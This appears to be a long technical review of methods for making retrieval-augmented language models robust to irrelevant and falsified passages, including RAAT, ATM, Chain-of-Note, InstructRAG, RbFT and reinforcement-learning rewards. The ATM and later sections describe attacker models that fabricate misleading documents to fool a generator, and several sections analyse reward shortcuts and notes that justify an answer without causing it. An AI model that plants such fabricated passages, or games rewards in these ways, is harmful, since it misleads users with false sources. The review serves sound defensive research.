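In RetRobust and RAFT, the developer sets the share of random passages or the number of distractors before training, and it stays the same even after the model has learned to ignore that kind of passage. Adversarial training adjusts the mixture as the model learns. At each step, the training program finds the input the model currently handles worst and updates the weights on it. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers looked for small changes to a picture that made a model mislabel it, then trained the model on the altered pictures.

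### Lowering the worst loss instead of the average

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss over the training data. A model can have a low average while still doing badly on counterfactual passages, provided it does well on everything else. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss for each question instead. Fang and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{da\in DA}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, da(x), y)\Big]$$

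In the formula, $DA$ is the set of possible versions of the input for a question $x$ with answer $y$, each with different passages. The inner maximum selects the version with the highest loss under the model's current weights $\theta$. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower that loss, averaged over the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Once the model improves on one kind of passage, another kind becomes the one with the highest loss, and training shifts to it.

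With images, finding the maximum means searching an enormous number of possible changes. Fang and colleagues prepared only four versions of each question, so they could find the worst by calculating four losses. This takes little compute, but it limits training to the kinds of bad passage they had prepared.

### RAAT, one update at a time

Retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT) uses 4,500 training questions from three datasets. Each question has four versions, all with the true answer as the target. One version has only a golden passage, and the other three each add an irrelevant, a related or a counterfactual passage. For the *General Hospital* question, the model might be given a correct cast list alone, or the same list with a page about bridges, Jason Gerhardt's biography, or a second cast list that names the wrong actor.

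The model computes the usual fine-tuning loss for all four versions. RAAT takes the largest, $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$, and adds a penalty on the gap between it and the smallest, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}}\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max}-\mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$$

The penalty is there to stop the model from specialising in one kind of bad passage. RAAT also adds a small classifier, a single linear layer that predicts from the model's internal state which of the four versions it is reading. The prediction doesn't feed into the answer, but training the classifier changes the weights that the answer depends on. Its loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, joins the other in a weighted sum:

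$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Fang and colleagues set $w_{\text{reg}}$ to 0.1, $w_{\text{ada}}$ to 2 and $w_{\text{cls}}$ to 1.

Suppose the four losses for one question are 0.4 with the golden passage alone, 0.7 with an irrelevant passage added, 1.2 with a related one and 1.5 with a counterfactual one. These are invented numbers. Then

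$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = 1.5 + 0.1\times(1.5-0.4)^2 = 1.621$$

If the classifier has learned nothing yet and gives each of the four types a probability of one quarter, its loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The total loss is $2\times1.621 + 1\times1.386 = 4.628$.

How the update treats each version matters more than the total. Differentiating $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = 1.22\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\max} - 0.22\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\min}$$

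where 0.22 is $2\times0.1\times1.1$. The counterfactual version gets somewhat more weight than it would without the penalty. The related version gets none, although its loss of 1.2 is nearly as bad. The golden-only version gets a negative weight, so the update pushes its loss *up*, because making the model worse on the easiest version also narrows the gap. That push is small and fades as the losses converge.

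The formula can also favour a model that ignores its passages. Such a model has the same loss on all four versions, so its gap is zero. If its closed-book loss were 1.3, then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ would also be 1.3, which is lower than 1.621, even though the model would be worse on three of the four versions. The average loss ranks the two models the other way, at 1.3 for the model that ignores its passages and 0.95 for the other. RAAT is partly protected against this because all four versions include a golden passage, and a model that finds and uses it can bring every loss below the closed-book level.

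### Most of the gain comes from showing every version

Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on 3,000 new questions in the same four versions. The table gives EM scores for Llama-2-7B after each kind of training. The model in the fourth row is the closest comparison to RAAT, since it was trained on all four versions of every question with the ordinary loss.

| Training | Golden only | + irrelevant | + related | + counterfactual | Average |
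|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 |
| Top two search results | 73.40 | 74.80 | 69.10 | 65.67 | 70.74 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 |
| All four versions, ordinary loss | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |
| RAAT without the classifier | 82.77 | 82.27 | 80.63 | 81.20 | 81.71 |
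| RAAT without the gap penalty | 83.03 | 79.86 | 80.57 | 82.80 | 81.57 |

RAAT averages 12.6 points higher than golden-only training. Training on all four versions with the ordinary loss accounts for 10.1 of those points, and the adversarial loss and the classifier together add the other 2.5.

The four-version model also had more training. Each question gave it four examples instead of one, so one pass through the data contained 18,000 examples, compared with 4,500 for the golden-only model. Fang and colleagues report no adjustment for this difference, which seems to have affected the scores. When the test input was only a golden passage, the four-version model still scored six points higher than the golden-only model, which was trained on exactly such inputs. Resistance to bad passages can't explain that gain, because the input contained none. The extra examples may have made the model better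 at finding answers and writing them in the expected form, though practice on cluttered inputs might also have made it read more carefully.

The input formats also differ. The four-version model was trained on the same arrangement it was tested on, usually a golden passage beside a bad one, while RetRobust's training passage may not contain the answer. Familiarity with the format seems to help. The model trained on the top two search results did better with an irrelevant passage added than with the golden passage alone, presumably because it was trained on two passages at a time.

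Extra training is a less likely explanation for RAAT's last 2.5 points. RAAT's training used 9,000 updates, one for each question in each of two passes, and only the largest and smallest answer losses affected each update. Removing the classifier lowered the score by 0.5 points, and removing the gap penalty lowered it by 0.7. If these effects add up, choosing the worst version accounts for the remaining 1.3 points or so. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Fang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs.

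The gap penalty had a larger effect on the score with irrelevant passages, which fell by 2.9 points without it. The score with counterfactual passages rose slightly. Fang and colleagues counted which versions RAAT selected during training and found that it selected the related and counterfactual ones more often. The model therefore trained little on irrelevant passages, and the penalty may have kept it from specialising too far in the other two types.

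### A golden passage is always there

Every training and test input includes one passage that contains the true answer, so the model has to choose between passages but never has to compare a lone false passage with its memory. RAAT therefore doesn't train the model for a case where the search system returns only the altered cast list.

The questions are also easier to research than most, because each must have two golden passages among its top ten search results. This rule kept 1,833 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items and 7,010 of the 11,313 from TriviaQA. The model is probably also more likely to remember facts that appear in several search results.

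Fang and colleagues explain on their code page that they made the counterfactual passages by entity substitution, using false names supplied by ChatGPT. RAAT scores only one point lower with counterfactual passages than with the golden passage alone. But the same procedure produced the training and test passages, so the model may only have learned to spot the mismatches that substitution leaves behind.

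Sun and colleagues tested the models on questions that the original Llama-2-7B could answer from memory but whose three retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. The original model got 85.8 percent of these right, and the RAAT model got 76.3 percent. On questions where only the passages had the answer, RAAT raised accuracy from 49.9 to 61.7 percent. RAAT seems to have taught the model to rely more on all passages, good and bad, rather than to ignore them. This is a natural result of training in which some passage always has the answer.

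The first comparison favours the original model somewhat, because its own closed-book answers determined which questions counted as remembered. RetRobust had the same disadvantage but still raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on this kind of question from 82.1 to 90.0 percent. Its training includes many passages without the answer, which gives the model practice at answering from memory.

### Does the model recognise the kinds of noise?

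Fang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models represented the four versions differently. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the input and plotted these states with t-SNE, which places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. The four versions didn't form clear groups for the golden-only and RetRobust models. For RAAT, inputs containing a counterfactual passage formed a group far from the other three versions, which stayed close together.

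Fang and colleagues take this as indirect support for RAAT. But some separation was expected, because the classifier's loss directly rewards it. It is more surprising that three of the four versions stayed together. The counterfactual version may stand out because two of its passages make the same kind of claim with different names. A model could detect that disagreement without identifying which name is false. The separation also did little to improve the answers, if the classifier contributed half a point.

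### Penalising uneven losses

RAAT's penalty uses only the largest and smallest losses. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, tested a penalty that uses all of them. They divide the training inputs into $m$ environments, such as golden passages, top search results and noisy results. With $\mathcal{R}_e(\theta)$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the training objective is

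$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathcal{R}_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal{R}_1(\theta),\dots,\mathcal{R}_m(\theta)\big)$$

where Var is the variance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A shortcut tends to work in some environments and fail in others. Repeating whichever name best fits the question, for example, works with golden passages and fails with counterfactual ones. Uneven losses are therefore a sign that the model is using a shortcut, and the penalty discourages them.

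Ding and colleagues call this invariant risk minimisation (IRM), although the formula comes from a related method, risk extrapolation (REx). IRM aims to learn an internal representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, explains that the usual version of IRM penalises the gradients of the losses with respect to that classifier, while REx penalises the variance of the losses.

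Suppose the four invented losses from before are the average losses in four environments. Their sum is 3.8 and their variance is 0.1825, so with $\beta=1$ the objective is about 3.98. The update weights the losses from 0.725 for the smallest to 1.275 for the largest, so every environment contributes, whereas RAAT gives the two middle losses no weight. In this example, the variance penalty also favours ignoring the passages less than RAAT does. A model with a closed-book loss of 1.3 in every environment would have no variance but a total loss of 5.2, and the objective would prefer it only if $\beta$ were above about 7.7.

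The method depends on how the developer chooses the environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a misleading feature can look stable if the environments don't vary the right things. If the same name-swapping program produces every counterfactual passage, the mismatch each swap leaves is a reliable clue throughout training, and evening out the losses doesn't train the model to stop using it.

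With the top five search results, Llama-2-7B trained with the variance penalty averaged 46.72 exact match (EM) over four datasets, compared with 40.74 for RetRobust and 40.64 for RAAT. Much of that lead came from WebQuestions, where the test had only 278 questions. RAAT had beaten RetRobust by 11 points on RAAT's own benchmark, but the two scored about the same here. On newer models, neither penalty did better than simpler training.

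### A second model that writes the bad passages

These methods all choose among passages prepared before training. In *ATM*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained one model, the attacker, to write new passages that target the current weaknesses of another, the generator. The generator is a Llama-2-7B chat model, and the attacker is a Mistral chat model of the same size.

The generator first goes through ordinary fine-tuning, which includes practice at answering without documents and at picking out the golden one. Then the two models train in alternating rounds. The attacker gets a question and a highly ranked document to imitate, and writes several misleading documents. Each fabricated document $d'$ gets a score for how unlikely it makes the true answer $a$, of $T_a$ tokens, when the generator $G$ reads that document alone:

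$$\mathrm{PPL}(d') = e^{\mathcal{L}(d')}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(d')$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the true answer. The score is called perplexity. A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.49 and a loss of 1.5 to 4.48. The attacker then trains by direct preference optimisation, with the highest-scoring document for each question as the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output.

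Next comes the generator's turn. Its input $D'$ is the original list of retrieved documents $D$ with the fabrications added and the order shuffled, so that position gives no clue. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid q, D') + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T_a}\mathrm{KL}\big[P_G(a_t \mid a_{<t};\, q, D)\,\big\|\,P_G(a_t \mid a_{<t};\, q, D')\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which trains the generator to give the true answer despite the fabrications. The second penalises any change that the fabrications make to the generator's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

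In one example, the question is which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*, and the answer is Padmé Amidala. In the first round, the attacker generated a passage claiming that Portman had secretly played a Sith Lord, but the passage also gave Queen Amidala as her best-known role and said there was no concrete evidence for the secret one. In later rounds, the attacker produced more usable wrong answers, including "Padmé Amidicla", which differs from the correct name by a few letters. To answer correctly, the generator would need the right spelling from its training or from another document.

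In the main test, each question came with five retrieved documents and five fabricated by Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model from the same company as the attacker. The table also shows results with documents fabricated by Llama-3-70B, and results on PopQA, a dataset the generator hadn't trained on. All scores are exact match (EM).

| Model | Natural Questions, Mixtral fabrications | Natural Questions, Llama-3 fabrications | PopQA |
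|---|---|---|---|
| ATM, before the first round | 46.26 | 41.36 | 34.09 |
| ATM, after one round | 49.53 | 43.68 | 42.06 |
| ATM, after two rounds | 54.21 | 44.12 | 37.62 |
| ATM, after three rounds | 53.74 | 46.34 | 40.15 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.26 | 49.14 | 37.69 |

Two rounds raised the score with Mixtral's fabrications by 8.0 points, to well above RAAT's 48.06. On TriviaQA they added only 2.0 points, and RAAT kept a small lead in EM. With fabrications by Llama-3-70B, two rounds added 2.8 points on Natural Questions, and ATM stayed behind RetRobust, which has the advantage of a larger base model. The generator may partly have learned to recognise how Mistral's models write, but it improved with every fabricator, so that can't be all it learned.

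Most of the gain on Natural Questions depended on the KL term. When Zhu and colleagues removed it and trained on the attacked lists with the ordinary loss, the score after two rounds was 46.88, hardly better than before the first. When they raised $\alpha$ to 0.5, the score fell to 41.70 after three rounds. The KL term has the same weakness as the gap penalty, since a generator that ignored its documents would give the same predictions for both lists. A large $\alpha$ may push the model to do this, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

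ATM also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training two models in turn. Zhu and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors and list the long training time as a limitation. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) still adopts the attacker and its training method as part of a larger search system.

More recent methods use different attackers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use a reward model that scores whether answers are correct. They rewrite passages to lower that reward, then train the answering model to raise it, moving from easy passages to hard ones to keep training stable. In *Compete to Complete* (2026), the opponent is the retriever, which learns to fetch both useful documents and useless ones that challenge the generator. Because the retriever finds documents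 rather than writing them, the generator can't identify the useless ones by the style of fabricated text.

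## Training models to assess passages before answering

RAAT's small classifier learns to predict which kind of passage the model is reading, but the model doesn't use that prediction when it answers. Other methods train the model to write out its assessment of the passage before answering. Asked who plays Jason and given Jason Gerhardt's biography, the model might write that Gerhardt played Cooper Barrett and that the passage doesn't name the actor who plays Jason, then answer "Steve Burton".

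This could help because the model conditions its answer on the written assessment, $n$, which changes the answer's probability from $P(a \mid q, d)$ to $P(a \mid q, d, n)$. If the assessment dismisses the biography, the model should be less likely to copy a name from it. But the biography, $d$, stays in the input, so the model can still write a sound assessment and copy the wrong name. It can also reach the right answer without using the assessment.

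### A note on every passage

In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write a short note on each passage before answering. The notes cover three cases. If a passage answers the question, the model takes the answer from it. If the passages only give useful background, the model combines them with what it learned in training. If the passages are irrelevant and the model can't answer from its training either, it writes "unknown".

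Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write notes and answers for 10,000 Natural Questions items. After people had checked a small part of this data, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on it with the standard loss, which averages over every target token. The notes are much longer than the answer. In a hypothetical example with 200 tokens of notes and a 3-token answer, the answer would make up about 1.5 percent of the average, so nearly all of the training would go into describing passages.

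For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama-2-7B on the same questions to answer directly. The table gives average EM over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions as the share of passages without the answer rises.

| Passages without the answer | Direct answer | Notes first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.93 | 67.65 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 62.96 | 65.74 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 61.19 | 63.26 | 2.07 |
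| 60% | 58.96 | 61.16 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 54.52 | 57.70 | 3.18 |
| 100% | 39.72 | 47.66 | 7.94 |

The notes helped most when no passage had the answer. They also helped by 2.7 points when every passage was good, so the improvement can't come from ignoring passages in general, or from resistance to noise alone. With ordinary search results on the full test sets, the gains were between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

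Yu and colleagues report that, when given only noisy passages, the note-writing model did nearly as well as a model trained and tested without passages, which would make it almost robust. The size of the remaining gap isn't clear, because their noise tests used only questions for which the search had found a golden passage, while the scores without passages cover all the questions, including harder ones.

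The refusal test used news questions from after May 2023, which Llama-2 could not have learned about in training. The note-writing model refused 15.0 percent of them and the direct model 6.1 percent. The paper's text reports an increase of 10.5 points, but these figures differ by 8.9. The exact match score fell from 15.6 to 13.7, so some of the extra refusals may have replaced correct answers.

### Do the notes help, or the data?

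Unlike the direct model, the note-writing model writes notes when it answers and was trained on thousands of pages of text written by GPT-4.

A variant that Yu and colleagues call hybrid training partly separates the two. The model spends half its training answering directly and half writing notes first, with a different prompt word for each. At test time, it only answers directly. This model scored slightly below the note-writing one and consistently above the one trained on direct answers alone. It took 0.6 seconds per question, compared with 12.0 for the note-writing model. Most of the benefit therefore remains when the model answers without writing notes. Learning to write them seems to have changed how it reads passages, or GPT-4's text taught it something else useful.

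Prompting GPT-4 to write notes, with no training, measures the effect of note-writing separately from the effect of training. GPT-4 averaged 63.1% accuracy when it answered directly from the passages, 64.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 65.7% with notes. Writing notes therefore helps a little by itself, but about half of the 2.6-point gain comes from writing any reasoning at all. The benefit was clearest on TriviaQA, where the retrieved passages lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 74.2% to 70.6% and the notes brought it back to 74.6%.

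Neither comparison shows whether Llama-2 needed *assessments* in its training data. Training a control model on equally long GPT-4 explanations that didn't discuss the passages would help settle that. An ablation of a later method comes close to this control.

### Explanations written from a known answer

Chain-of-Note needs a stronger model to write its training data. In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) had the model being trained write its own. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and asked it to pick out the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. If no passage supported the answer, the model had to explain the answer from its own knowledge. They then fine-tuned the same model to produce these explanations from the question and passages alone.

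When at least one passage contained the answer, 98 percent of the explanations matched it. Over all training questions, 89 percent did, because explanations matched much less often when no passage was relevant. Questions without a relevant passage are the same impossible examples that caused problems in noisy fine-tuning. The model learns to produce an explanation it could originally write only because the prompt included the answer.

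The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain a correct answer. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, so its scores measure how many of those answers the output includes. All the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test set | No training | Fine-tuned on plain answers | RetRobust | InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.3 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.4 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
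| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| 2WikiMQA | 43.4 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 57.2 |
| ASQA | 40.0 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 47.6 |

InstructRAG did best on every dataset, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this way of scoring favours long outputs. An explanation that mentions several names is more likely to include the right one. When GPT-4o judged the Natural Questions answers instead, InstructRAG's lead over plain fine-tuning fell from 9.1 points to 4.6.

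Wei and colleagues also tried training on explanations that the model had written from its own knowledge, given the question and the correct answer but not the passages. This gave 64.5 on PopQA, compared with 66.2 for explanations written with the passages and 61.0 for plain answers. About two thirds of InstructRAG's gain on PopQA therefore remained when the explanations contained no assessment of the passages. On ASQA, where training on these explanations gave 45.2, just over a third of the gain remained.

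A fixed sentence naming the passages that contained the answer's exact words did worse, scoring 59.6 on PopQA, lower than plain answers, and 46.3 on ASQA. String matching often picks the wrong passages, so this result doesn't quite show how well correct assessments would work without explanations. Still, much of what InstructRAG teaches on PopQA seems to be explaining an answer before giving it, which would help with or without noise.

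### Is a written assessment evidence of how the model answered?

A model that correctly dismisses Gerhardt's biography in a note and then answers "Steve Burton" may only appear to be using the passages selectively. It could have settled on Burton from memory and written the note to match. InstructRAG builds its training examples in this order, starting with the answer and then generating an explanation that reaches it.

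An assessment can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. KAFT's relevance labels come after the answer, so they can't influence it, but Chain-of-Note's notes come before it and can. To test whether a note influenced a particular answer, a researcher can edit the note and leave everything else unchanged. If the edited note accepted Gerhardt's biography as a good source and the model still answered "Steve Burton", the note wasn't determining the answer. RAFT's word-for-word quotations are easier to check against the passage, but a model can also quote a passage accurately and then give an answer it already had.

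The distinction between a model's assessment of the passages and its answer matters most to users when one is right and the other is wrong. An assessment that doesn't affect the answer can reassure users without making the system any safer.

### Judging passages as a separate exercise

If most of the benefit comes from training the model to write assessments, it may not need to write them when it answers. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 on two separate tasks. In the detection task, the model reads five passages and labels each as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the answering task, it reads a list of passages that includes bad ones and gives the correct answer without commenting on them. At test time the model only answers, which takes about as long as it did before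 fine-tuning.

The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Tu and colleagues took the related passages from search results ranked below fiftieth and drew the irrelevant ones at random from the whole collection. To make the incorrect ones, they had Llama-3.2-3B invent a wrong answer and rewrite the original results to support it. They labelled every original search result as helpful, although many probably weren't, so the detection labels contain errors.

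They also trained versions on one task at a time, for the same number of steps. The detection-only version was also trained on questions with the original search results so that it would learn to answer. The table gives EM for Llama, averaged over the three datasets. In the last three columns, all five passages are bad.

| Training | Original results | Low-ranked | Irrelevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
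| None | 43.8 | 16.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Detection, and answering from original results | 49.7 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering despite bad passages | 42.7 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Both tasks (RbFT) | 48.4 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 33.8 |

The last two rows show that adding the detection task raised the score with original results by 5.7 points and the scores with bad passages by 2.2 to 3.5. Training only to answer despite bad passages had slightly lowered the score with original results, as would happen if the model had learned to rely a little less on all passages, but adding detection more than reversed that drop. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 41.5 with the answering task alone and 45.4 with both. This is some of the better evidence that practice at judging passages teaches a model to use them selectively, because a model that had only learned to rely less on every passage would have done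 worse with the original results.

The second row is harder to interpret because nobody trained a version on the original results without the detection task. We therefore can't tell how much of the 49.7 came from detection and how much from practice at short answers.

Oddly, the trained model in the last row scored higher with five falsified passages than with five irrelevant ones, 33.8 against 28.2. The untrained model scored 26.5 closed-book. If the trained model had ignored all its passages, the two scores would be about equal, so it must have got something useful from the falsified ones. One example asks for the Canadian city where the group that took over Roden Brothers in 1953 had its headquarters. The falsified passages repeatedly mention Toronto but still name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, so a model that can recall where that company was based can answer "Montreal". The RbFT model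 did so, while the untrained model answered "Toronto".

Clues like this would also help against real misinformation when someone changes one fact in a passage and leaves the rest. But Llama-3.2-3B wrote the falsified passages for both training and testing from the same instructions, so RbFT may have learned how that model writes false passages, and perhaps to avoid the name emphasized in them.

### Training on preferred and rejected answers

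Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to write. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *PA-RAG*, also showed it what not to write, using direct preference optimisation. (The name is a coincidence. Bhushan and colleagues' PA-RAG is a different method.) For an input $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the standard loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

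where $P_0$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss doesn't depend on *why* one answer is better, so the model may pick up any feature that separates the two.

Wu and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 58,900 examples to answer from golden passages and cite them by number, then give it three stages of preference training. The first stage penalises the model for overlooking golden passages. The input contains up to five of them, and the preferred answer includes every correct answer they contain. The rejected answer is incomplete because the model wrote it with some of those passages removed.

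The second stage adds four bad passages to the golden ones, two on the question's subject and two taken from other questions. The preferred answer was written without the bad passages, and the rejected answer is an incomplete one the model gave with them present. The third stage corrects citations.

Before this training, a typical mistake was to answer that Erika Flores played Ingrid on *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*. One passage in the input was about Flores, who played a different character on the show. Another named the two actresses who played Ingrid, and after the training the model gave both.

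A model can't succeed in the first two stages by ignoring its passages unless it already remembers the complete answer. But every preference pair in these stages comes with golden passages, so the model gets no practice at falling back on memory. None of the bad passages is counterfactual, either.

The order of the stages mattered a great deal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that appeared in Llama-2-7B's outputs after different versions of the training.

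| Training after the first fine-tuning | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 42.76 | 54.59 | 68.51 |
| Using good passages only | 43.95 | 47.75 | 60.11 | 71.61 |
| Ignoring bad passages only | 25.91 | 32.23 | 52.52 | 37.52 |
| Both, mixed together | 33.72 | 37.84 | 61.43 | 45.66 |
| Ignoring bad, then using good | 44.74 | 47.09 | 61.78 | 71.28 |
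| Using good, then ignoring bad | 46.37 | 48.03 | 62.99 | 72.36 |
| Same order, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 32.17 | 37.02 | 47.01 | 62.56 |

Training a model only to ignore bad passages lowered its TriviaQA score by 31 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to "indiscriminate neglect of most documents", because the model may not have learned to ignore only the irrelevant ones. If so, a model has to learn to use passages before it can learn which ones to ignore.

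The scores fit that explanation only partly. The score fell by just 2 points on Natural Questions, which supplied about 90 percent of the pairs in this stage, but collapsed on TriviaQA, which supplied none. A model that neglected documents in general should have done worse on both. It should also still have been able to answer from memory, as Yu and colleagues' closed-book version of Llama-2-7B did when it scored 63.19 EM on TriviaQA under a stricter measure. It seems more likely that the training damaged the model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, though learning to cite a passage for each claim may also have stopped it from using its memory.

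Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, in the same order, lowered every score below its starting value (last row), which shows that the rejected answers matter.

The citation stage offers evidence on whether improving a model's stated judgments of passages also improves its answers. The two texts in each training pair are identical up to one citation and differ only in that citation. On ASQA, the stage raised citation precision, which falls when the model cites irrelevant passages, from 71.6 to 76.8, but the share of correct answers barely changed, from 46.37 to 46.16. This makes sense because each citation comes after the claim it supports.

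### Rewarding the outcome

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the target. The model tries each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones likelier. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, attempt $i$ counts according to its advantage over the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

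where $r_i$ is its reward. Lee and colleagues, who measured how badly distractors affect reasoning models, used GRPO to train three of them. Their training set, NoisyInstruct, gives each question in one of four forms: alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. The distractors are of the same kinds as in their benchmark.

The simplest reward depends only on whether a judge model accepts the final answer. Lee and colleagues point out that this can't distinguish an answer grounded in the input from one the model remembered. A model that already knows the answer can therefore earn the reward while ignoring the hint. But if every attempt is right, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't train the model to ignore hints. On harder questions, where some attempts are right and others wrong, a model should earn the reward more often when it reads the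 hint. On questions with only a distractor, the reward instead favours ignoring the added text.

The second reward, called RARE, applies to part of the reasoning. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked section, and the judge compares that section with the correct reference. A model can't reliably earn this reward by ignoring its input, though it could when it has memorized the same fact. RARE doesn't require the model to *use* the reference, because a separate reward covers the answer.

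The table gives simple averages over the three retrieval benchmarks, SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique, with hard distractors.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Earlier methods mostly started from models that had no long-reasoning ability to lose, and the resulting models were often tested on the same datasets they were trained on. In this study, the training questions came from a general collection and the test questions came from other sources. Reinforcement learning avoids some of the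 damage because the model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's text.

RARE's extra benefit is less consistent. It added about two points for each Qwen model, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's score on all three retrieval benchmarks. Lee and colleagues report that RARE improved on the outcome reward for every model and every kind of distractor over all eleven benchmarks, which also include mathematics, bias and tool use. The largest of those gains, for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be partly an error. The paper lists a rise in the harmonic mean from 38.1 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores behind the 55.5 is about 44.6.

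They also counted the reasoning traces in which a distractor had misled the model. The share of these traces fell steadily during training with RARE, while the reward for correct answers rose higher than it did with outcome-only training. The falling share is more direct evidence than a better final score because it concerns what the model wrote before answering. It still doesn't establish that the copied reference kept the model from being misled.

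### Rewarding each judgment

*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards three decisions separately. The model splits a question into smaller ones. For each one, it decides whether to search, labels every retrieved passage as golden, inconsequential (related but not needed) or irrelevant, and then answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns this format by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Much of the text in these solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

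The search reward depends on whether the model could have answered without a passage:

| | Closed-book answer wrong | Closed-book answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Model searches | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model doesn't search | −1 | 0.5 |

If the model's closed-book answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $1-1.5p$ for searching and $1.5p-1$ for not searching. Searching earns more when $p$ is below two thirds. A model that never searched would therefore have a negative average reward unless its closed-book answers were right at least two thirds of the time.

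For each passage label, the reward is

$$r=\tanh\big(6\,(p_{\text{correct}}-p_{\text{rival}})\big)$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the model gives to the right label and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest it gives to a wrong one. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 earn 0.95, and reversing them earns −0.95. A model could try to earn this by dismissing everything. In Wang and colleagues' count of search results for the smaller questions, 46 to 53 percent were irrelevant, so a model that confidently labelled every passage irrelevant would be right about half the time and earn roughly nothing. This reward does require reading. But it pays for the label, whatever the model then does with the passage.

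The third reward depends on how a judge model scores the answers, so the model can earn it from memory.

ARMOR trains on one of the three decisions at a time. A scheduler is most likely to pick the one whose reward has moved furthest from its previous best, though each has at least a 5 percent chance. The model makes only two attempts per question, and if both decide to search, they get equal rewards and GRPO provides no training signal. ARMOR therefore calculates advantages by comparing each attempt with attempts across the whole batch of questions.

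The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that GPT-5 judged correct, averaged over 2WikiMQA, Musique and HotpotQA. Every row except the first includes the supervised stage.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, with retrieval | 38.90 |
| Supervised stage only | 52.20 |
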